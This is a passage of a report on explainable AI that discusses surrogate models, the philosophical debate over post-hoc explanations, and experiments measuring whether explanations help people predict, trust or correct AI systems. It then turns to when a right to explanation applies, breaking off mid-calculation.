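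| Elimination | A shorter version that mentions only the payment record, for the refused applicant | Passes |
| Elimination | The same short version, for an applicant with a stable job and a clean record | Fails |

The full surrogate passes elimination too easily. A surrogate of 1,000J + P would also pass because it uses both features, even though its weights are absurd. Elimination can catch an explanation that leaves out something important, but not one that gives features the wrong weights, so there is good reason to use it with map.

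The refused applicant scores 20 with her job and would score 0 without it, so the lender refuses her either way. Her missed payment is enough to explain the refusal. But if the applicant with a clean record lost her job, her score would fall from 70 to 10 and the lender would refuse her, so an explanation of her approval that left out the job would be seriously misleading.

By Strevens's standard, the full surrogate also explains why the lender refused the first applicant. It is wrong about how many points a clean record adds for someone without a job, but she has a job. It is also right that a clean record would add 50 points to her score, as long as she keeps the job. If she plans to leave, the surrogate's falsehood makes a difference, just as the interactions between molecules do at high pressure. The lender could address this by adding "this applies only while you have a stable job" to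 its letter.

So the rationalisation objection, as Fleisher states it, fails. This surrogate computes a different function from the lender's and is sometimes wrong, but it can still give the applicant a correct understanding of her refusal. The objection succeeds against anyone who presents the surrogate as a description of how the program works, because neither of the lender's programs multiplies anything by 50.

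The lender could also follow Sullivan's suggestion and use two simple models, 20 + 50P for people with stable jobs and 10P for everyone else. Each is exact for the people it covers. But if the original model had hundreds of interacting features, the lender might need an enormous number of simple models.

### Not knowing what was left out

We could easily add the warning about the job because we know the lender's whole rule. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, point out that people who explain neural networks usually lack this advantage. They agree with Fleisher that a simplified model can in principle give some genuine understanding. But a physicist or an economist chooses what to leave out of a simplified model, and so has a reasonable idea of when the omission might matter. Someone who fits a surrogate to a neural network does not know how the network gets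 from input to output, so they cannot easily tell what the surrogate omits or when the omission will matter. Knoks and Raleigh returned to the subject in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025).

Fleisher replies to this kind of worry that scientists are in much the same position. They can study the evolution of bats, or subatomic particles, only through models, and they trust those models because they predict well and have other virtues. This reply has some merit. Nobody can rerun the evolution of bats, so in one respect software is even easier to study than nature, since anyone with access to an algorithmic model can run it again on any inputs they like.

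But nobody can run the model on every combination of many features, and the surrogate may fail on an untested one. The worry therefore remains for large models. It is a reason to test surrogates widely and report what the tests covered, but not to give up on surrogates.

Juan Durán, whose work Knoks and Raleigh discuss, thinks typical post-hoc explanations are no better than Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Ptolemy's astronomy could account for why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, but we don't think it explained this, because the real cause is that the Earth is also moving. Durán thinks an explanation needs some formal connection to the model it explains, such as a similarity of structure. Knoks and Raleigh reply that similarities are easy to find unless someone specifies which ones count.

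Strevens's condition is one way to specify them. The motion of the Earth makes a difference to what we see in the sky, so Ptolemy's model distorts something the condition doesn't allow it to distort. The toy surrogate distorts the value of a clean record to people without jobs, which makes no difference to the refused applicant. Durán's comparison is a good reason not to rely on accurate predictions alone, but it doesn't show that all surrogates are like Ptolemy's model.

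Durán and Karin Jongsma would rather ask whether a medical model is reliable than try to explain it. Knoks and Raleigh agree that a good record is sometimes enough for trust, but only if future cases resemble past ones. They think this assumption is fairly safe for standardised scans of a single organ, and much less safe when the inputs vary more. Trusting a model because of its record may be justified, but it does not give any understanding of the model.

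### Small models of the whole system

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends rule lists and small decision trees that imitate an entire model. Páez compares them to scientists' toy models, such as Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Schelling's model is too simple to describe any real city, but it helps people understand how segregation could arise.

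Páez acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a toy model and a full scientific model both represent something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model. That model usually contains correlations useful for prediction rather than causal laws. Páez therefore judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. If it helps them make inferences about the model and use it well, it has given them some understanding, even though its structure does not resemble the model's.

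Knoks and Raleigh summarise earlier work in which Páez held that black boxes cannot be explained in the traditional sense, because explanations have to be true. In his view, people could still understand a black box in the way an engineer uses Newton's physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. Fleisher and Páez disagree more about the word "explanation" than about what people can learn from a surrogate.

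Páez prefers small models of the whole system because explanations of single decisions are fragile. In one experiment, adding a constant to all the input data did not affect the model's performance but led several explanation methods to give incorrect attributions. Heatmaps are also imprecise. A heatmap of an X-ray may highlight the right part of a lung without showing what in that part mattered, and a doctor may then take it as confirming what she already believed.

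However, a model of the whole system can be wrong about the person who needs the explanation, as the one-question tree was about the refused applicant. That tree might help a new employee understand the lender's business, but the local surrogate would be better for the applicant. Small changes in the data also change trees a lot, and a tree that is accurate enough may be too large to read. Páez says that only studies with users can establish when a tree is more than a toy model. Páez recommends at least combining the two kinds of explanation, which is easier to defend than replacing one with the other.

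### Claims about the world

Scientists often want to learn about a disease or the climate, not just about their model of it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough for this, however good both are. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the world works.

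They begin with neural networks that other researchers had trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training. Heatmaps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the images' edges and on the markers that show which side of the body is which. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so these details happened to predict the diagnosis. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

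The heatmaps were faithful, but they highlighted the markers the same way they highlighted signs of disease. People could tell the markers were irrelevant only because they knew something about radiology and where the images came from.

Testing at new hospitals exposed this problem, but it would not expose a false clue present at every hospital. Suppose that sick patients everywhere lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A model that detects their position will make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, and no amount of ordinary data will distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient lying as healthy patients do. They could create one by adding signs of disease to a healthy patient's X-ray, or look for a ward that puts everyone in the same position. Either approach would rely on prior knowledge of the disease or the ward.

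Even a model that is right in every possible case may work differently from the thing it predicts. In the toy lender example, suppose the formula is a law of nature and the table is a scientist's model of it. The table predicts perfectly, but a faithful explanation of it would describe looking up stored answers, and the scientist would be wrong to conclude that nature works that way.

Oh and Jin argue that if scientists build causal assumptions into the model so that it has to work roughly as the world does, the knowledge comes from those assumptions and not from the explanation. They do accept that explanations can suggest how something might work, so that scientists can test it. Even this requires some outside knowledge, because otherwise nobody could tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the data.

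Their argument is convincing, but it does not refute Fleisher, who claims only that surrogates help people understand models. It also isn't a reason to prefer interpretable models. The asthma graph in the additive model of pneumonia deaths accurately showed how the model treated asthma, but a doctor could recognize only from medical knowledge that the model was wrong.

The argument is also compatible with *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024), an earlier paper by one of the co-authors. Oh compares opaque models to human experts, who often perform reliably and rationalise their decisions afterwards, and argues that scientists can gain knowledge by interpreting such models if they check the interpretations against evidence. The comparison supports trusting a reliable model more than it supports believing the explanation, because a chess master may choose excellent moves and still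 be wrong about how she found them.

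## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Fleisher and Páez both judge a simplified explanation partly by what people can do with it. An explanation might help someone predict a system's outputs, catch its errors, decide when to rely on it, contest a decision, or get a better decision next time. Experiments with human participants show that an explanation can help with one of these tasks but have no effect on another, or make it harder.

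### Predicting a model and catching its errors

The language models in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues predicted other models better after reading those models' explanations. Explanations can also help people predict a model if it is small enough. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, in which the explanation was the model itself and so could not be inaccurate. The model estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood by multiplying each feature by a fixed number and adding up the results. Some participants had a version with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others had one with eight. Some could see the fixed numbers, and others were given the model as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same estimates for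 all but one of them.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of a series of apartments. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see how the two-feature model worked guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although copying the model would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate on average.

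Participants who could see the model were also worse at correcting a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the bad estimate than those who could not. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American norm.

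The likely cause is information overload. In the last experiment, some participants also got a note saying an apartment was unusual, and for them the gap between the visible and hidden models essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people gave their own estimates before learning there was a model. Those who then saw its numbers corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

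The visible eight-feature model was harder to predict than any other, including the black boxes. Eight terms is very few compared with the 4,456 in the hospital readmission model. The participants were not estate agents, and someone who used the same model every day might do better. Even so, it is not safe to assume that people will catch more of a model's errors once they can read its rules, an assumption on which Rudin's argument partly depends.

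### Deciding when to rely on advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect output from an AI system, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. If a question has two possible answers, the accuracy of a person who gets advice is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

where p is the share of the advice that is right, a is the share of right advice the person accepts, and w is the share of wrong advice the person accepts. A good explanation should raise a and lower w.

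Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow an AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. They trust the AI more but are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is right 87% of the time, their accuracy still rises by 7.4 points, because they gain 8.7 points from right advice and lose 1.3 from wrong advice. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look helpful.

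This may account for some early successes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI would usually have done better alone. In one experiment, people telling fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help from the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

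Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

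On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88%, and explanations made no significant difference on this or the other tasks. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easier for people to see.

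Bansal and colleagues found that highlights chosen by a person worked no better than those LIME produced. They also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, which helps only if they can find the right answer without it, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Experts have the same difficulty. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

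The clinicians also used deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a benefit from the heatmaps of up to 7 points.

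These heatmaps correctly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, and the clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that these parts did not matter to the diagnosis. But even with an accurate explanation, they had to notice the highlighted bones, work out that the model was responding to age, and reconsider a diagnosis it had already suggested.

Other medical studies have mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap.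 The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### High fidelity and misplaced trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether an explanation that closely matched a bad model could persuade people to use it. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use in bail decisions. The students clearly favored leaving out race and gender, and their top choices to include were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

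The researchers built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They fitted three surrogates to it, each a list of if-then rules. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
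| Surrogate with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two preferred facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The misleading surrogates could match the model because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender, so anyone who checked only their fidelity would have approved them.

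The students had also been told that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. That warning was true, but it did not mention that an explanation might leave out race, and most of the students still trusted the model after seeing a misleading surrogate. Six other students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but letting people ask about race addresses that omission more directly than a general warning does.

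### The meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI on their own. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation did not account for the differences between studies.

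Haag (2026) more directly examined what explanations add in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combines results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people with the advice alone. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' findings and means that most of the benefit comes from the advice. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small benefit from explanations may be an overestimate.

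A more hopeful result comes from Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 studies and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. Without this feedback, people had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people with AI to the better of the two alone, in standard deviations:

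| Did participants get explanations? | Did they get feedback? | Difference from the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Yes | Yes | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations mainly help people who can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation between studies, because none of the 74 experiments varied the feedback. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants beat both the AI and people working alone, but did just as well without explanations.

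Feedback is also hard to get in many settings where people want explanations. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan. A doctor may learn the correct diagnosis weeks later or not at all.

### Explanations from language models

The older experiments mostly used highlighted words, heatmaps or small models. Language models produce fluent arguments, which may be more persuasive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 people who had finished high school. For each of eight questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, participants judged whether a language model's answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

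There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The results, in percent, were:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
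| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, right or wrong, but their figures support a weaker claim. The full reasoning led people to accept right answers more often but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so that increase could easily be chance, as could the 7-point improvement from seeing both sides.

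If the improvement is real, its value depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Among 1,000 answers, people who saw both sides would accept about 7 fewer wrong answers than people who saw the full reasoning, but would also reject about 66 more right ones. Showing both sides would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it may well be in medicine.

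The experiment also shows that people can feel they understand how an AI reached its answer more than they actually do. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument received the most favourable ratings (83%), although a different model had written it after the answer was complete. The full reasoning, which the answering model had at least produced while working towards its answer, received the fewest (56.5%).

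When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Part of this difference arose because the reasoning they found unhelpful mostly came with wrong answers, but the feeling of having understood was still a bad reason to accept an answer.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians made estimates alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations too. The explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it, but their confidence kept rising. Some of that increase may have come from doing the task a third time. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred and trusted one interface even though they performed worse with it.

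Many studies ask people only whether they like an explanation, but a good rating does not show that people find more errors. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided a language model's reasoning into separate steps that people could check and correct, and users rated it significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary written reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) shows the need for something like this. People looking for errors in that study complained that the reasoning was long and repetitive and jumped between steps, and some checked it by searching the web instead.

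### Where explanations helped

Explanations seem to help most when they give people information they do not already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments on this basis. All three kinds of explanation improved people's ability to spot deceptive text, which is hard to do unaided. None helped much in judging whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations added little to what readers could already see.

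Similar past cases may be more informative than highlighted features. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and others in which non-experts classified cases with an AI's help. Only explanations that showed similar cases improved overall performance. In one of the experiments, people who saw the AI's advice with important features highlighted did worse, on average, than people who had no AI. But Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation across the wider literature, so two experiments are not enough to recommend showing similar cases everywhere.

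Some explanations have also helped clinicians reject bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes an experiment that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. The review also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on AI when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

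Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts. Those who had to consider a plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those who had to consider "what if" questions missed them most often. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small.

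Telling people about a system's limits sometimes helps. The note about unusual apartments worked, but the law students' warning about correlation did not. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses helped people control a changing system better. To be useful, a warning may have to specify when the system is likely to be wrong. If so, the toy lender's note that its explanation applies only while the applicant has a stable job should help more than a general statement that the explanation is approximate.

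### Contesting a decision and getting a better one

Participants in these experiments were in the position of a doctor, a loan officer or a software buyer. An applicant can check an explanation against what she knows about her own case, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, but a loan officer sees only the file. So the small average benefit in the meta-analyses is not evidence that explanations fail to help people contest decisions.

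To test whether explanations help applicants, researchers could put errors in some applicants' files and count how many applicants found them with and without an explanation. They would also need to count how many people with correct files wasted time on an appeal. To test recourse, they could follow applicants who made the suggested change and record how many then got the loan.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people who were not medical experts saw counterfactual images or one of two kinds of feature attribution. The counterfactuals scored highest on questionnaires about understanding, trust and satisfaction. But an applicant could give a counterfactual the highest score on all three and still be unable to make the change it describes.

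## How the stakes of a decision should set the explanation required

Explanations cost money and can be wrong, and in most experiments so far they helped people only slightly. An organisation might reasonably skip them when little depends on the decision. Philosophers disagree about when people still have a right to an explanation, and whether good test results can replace one.

### A right to plan and to object

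In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to score its teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. A private company had built it, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses the case to argue for a moral right to explanation. The right protects what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes corrected. The toy lender's applicant plans around the rules when she keeps up her payments to qualify, and she needs a correction if the missed payment on her record is someone else's.

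Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what powerful people may do at their own discretion. A right must protect an important, widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept. She thinks the right to explanation meets these conditions in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many lenders.

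A bare fact about the decision is not enough for this purpose. Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of "red". Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state the rule they used and their main reasons for using it. To plan, people also need to know what generally leads to the outcome they want.

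She considers the serious objection that a simple explanation may be false, a detailed one may be impossible to understand, and tailoring one to each person may cost too much. She accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. In response, she proposes requiring only the high-level rule, which is Creel's functional transparency, and providing experts who help people use it free of charge, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. For example, an Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing anything more about how the program had handled their case.

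This answer works better for the Australian program than for a neural network, because people wrote the Australian rule and so someone could state it exactly. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on surrogates and similar techniques, which she calls possible and cheap. They are cheap, but a free expert who had only the toy lender's linear surrogate would wrongly tell an unemployed applicant with a clean record to expect a loan.

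Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only a rough explanation, and proposes a test based on stakes. If little depends on the decision, the right to an explanation does not apply. If a high-stakes decision imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as all the competitors are equally well placed to use it. She adds that the surrounding institutions matter. For instance, when banks use several different scoring models, an applicant has less need for a personal explanation from any one of them.

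The philosophy paper *No right to an explanation* argues, by contrast, that people have no such right in most cases or for most kinds of explanation.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

A bank manager who refuses a loan can usually give a reason, but it may not be what influenced him. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that critics of opaque software forget this. They cite research suggesting that prejudicial news coverage affects judges much as it affects jurors. Judges' written reasons can hide their real ones, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was honest. Having to justify a decision is only a partial remedy, because people can be swayed by reasons that tell them nothing. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier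 if she added "because I have to make copies".

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think software should give the sort of explanation people give each other. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons, and the "design stance", which explains it by how the parts of a system work together. We don't expect judges to explain their decisions by describing their neurons. Similarly, a lender's software should have to disclose which factors counted and what would have changed the result, but not its internal workings. In this report's terms, it should have to provide functional but not structural transparency.

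They also think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. They would make an exception if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since it would then make sense to hold machines to what they can achieve. A research team described in The Psychologist, a British magazine, similarly argued that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only think we understand may harm society. The magazine's writer pointed out that someone first has to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

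The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency for software and people, using the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. Its stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the plane's nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing. This is true, but it does not tell an engineer that the design should have been able to cope with a faulty sensor. Engineers can study and change software in ways that nobody can study and change a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for how software makes decisions than for how people do, and should by default expect more transparency from software.

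They also argue that some networks have no intentional explanation. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a strange combination of pixel values that doesn't match any belief a person could state. An approximate explanation might describe this combination in words, but we could not tell whether the description was right, so they think we would have to explain the network by its design instead.

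The argument from the crash is convincing for engineers and accident investigators, but it does not show that passengers or people refused a loan need the same information. The argument about networks is weaker, because knowing a network's general design does not reveal how it recognises a dog, and the circuits researchers extract are also approximations.

Even when the stakes are the same, we can reasonably demand more testing of a model than of a person, because the model is much cheaper to test. Zerilli and colleagues agree with their critics that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. A regulator can run a lender's model on thousands of invented applicants who differ only in race, but cannot do this with a loan officer, who would get tired and notice the pattern.

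An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, gives a different reason for keeping the human standard in government. If an agency has to explain a decision as it always has, it remains fully responsible for that decision, and people can question the decision in ordinary language. But this only helps if the official giving the explanation knows enough about the software to answer truthfully.

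### Reliability instead of explanation

Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues from cases like this that medicine should care more about whether something works than about why. Plausible theories have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got cancer and died more often than those who did not.

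London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". He wants regulators to limit medical software to specific tasks that tests have shown it performs accurately, much as they approve a drug for a specific illness.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold", similarly want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. A trial can measure how well software performs when doctors use it. They also suggest letting doctors change the inputs and see how the output responds. This is a good idea, and it is also a way to get functional transparency, so they disagree with defenders of explanation less than it first appears.

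Babic and colleagues make one important exception. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses software to predict kidney damage and decide who gets one, they would require an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, because patients competing for a scarce resource should be able to see in advance how the hospital will choose. They would accept a black box for diagnosing a heart condition if it is more accurate, even though a wrong diagnosis could be just as deadly. So the explanation required must depend on whether the decision establishes a fact about a patient or allocates a resource, as well as on how much is at stake.

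Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more theoretical defence of reliability. They point out that software which explains an opaque model may itself be opaque, in which case we would also need a reason to trust the explanation. They propose that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's results if there is good evidence that it is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

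Their objection to explanations seems to rule out too much. If a record of reliable results can justify trust in an opaque diagnosis, a record of accurate explanations should be able to do the same for an opaque explainer. Researchers can build such a record by changing the inputs an explanation mentions and running the model again. The objection is a good reason to test explanations before relying on them, but not to do without them.

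Durán and Jongsma separate the question of what to believe from the question of what to do. A reliable model may justify a doctor in believing that a patient has cancer, but whether to give chemotherapy also depends on what the patient wants. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that the two questions are often hard to separate. Software that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in assumption about how much pain is worth an extra year of life. If the software is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find the assumption and disagree with it.

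A model's reliability can also lapse, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the risk disappears, the model may go on diagnosing severe cancer there. Some of these patients will have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to recognise afterwards. A new trial could reveal the problem, but a doctor who knew that the model used patients' addresses might suspect it much sooner.

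Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that a less accurate but interpretable model may sometimes be better for patients, because human factors can prevent a model's accuracy from improving their health. They turn London's phrase around and say that the preference for black boxes could be lethal in such cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the related argument that approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Both claims are empirical, and experiments have given mixed results, so a hospital would do best to test the model with and without explanations and see which helps its patients more.

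Blackman, reviewing this debate, finds the case against black boxes compelling for systems that act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks an explanation. This seems right, because a doctor who gets a second opinion from opaque software can still examine the patient, a protection that is missing when the software treats the patient alone.

### Justifying the whole system

Dancy (2023), in *Transparency*, asks what we need to know about an algorithm to justify using it on people at all, rather than what to tell one person about one decision. We always need to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what a person will do, we also need to know which facts influence the prediction. For software that looks for tumours, the error rates might be enough, but a court that uses a reoffending score should also know whether the score depends on the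 defendant's postcode. Dancy thinks we can learn all this by testing the algorithm on data and varying its inputs, without examining the code.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, want the public to know the algorithm's purpose as well. They object that a counterfactual presupposes that the features it mentions are a proper basis for the decision. Even a true counterfactual can mislead people about fairness. If a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, its counterfactuals will never mention race. If a lender includes race to equalise error rates between groups, a counterfactual may say that a white applicant would have got the loan, which makes an attempt at fairness look like discrimination.

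They ask for four kinds of information, which they illustrate with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists:

- **Value:** what the system is for, and what limits it has to respect. The stadium wants to prevent attacks without treating groups unfairly or disrupting matches.
- **Translation:** how the designers turned these aims into something measurable. They might count admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad.
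- **Performance:** how well the system meets its aims, and on what data the designers tested it.
- **Consistency:** evidence that the same rule applies to everyone.

A security expert would probably object to the translation, since letting in a terrorist is far worse than making a fan miss a match. Loi and colleagues want people to have this kind of argument. A letter telling one fan that his face resembled a photograph would not give anyone enough information to start it.

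They also argue that if a system's aims and error rates are justified and its owners apply it consistently, its individual decisions are justified too, including those based on wrong predictions. Some borrowers whom a good model rejects would have repaid, and no lender can identify them all in advance. But this argument does not cover factual mistakes. If a lender confuses an applicant's payment records with someone else's, she can accept the rule and still have a strong complaint. She needs an explanation of her own case to discover the mistake, so publishing the system's design cannot replace individual explanations.

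Pamuk, who warned that counterfactuals give the state power over the people who follow them, also prefers a justification of the whole system, based on standards that citizens set through politics. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to find foreign students whose social media accounts appeared to support terrorist groups, and would revoke their visas. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence. The department could have published the phrases its software looks for, but this would not have settled whether the government should judge students this way.

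### An illustrative calculation

A lender that has justified its system still has to decide whether to send an explanation with each refusal. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how the stakes affect this choice. The net benefit of explaining one refusal is

H × (ecq − (1 − q)m) − K

where

- H is the harm of a wrong refusal, in euros
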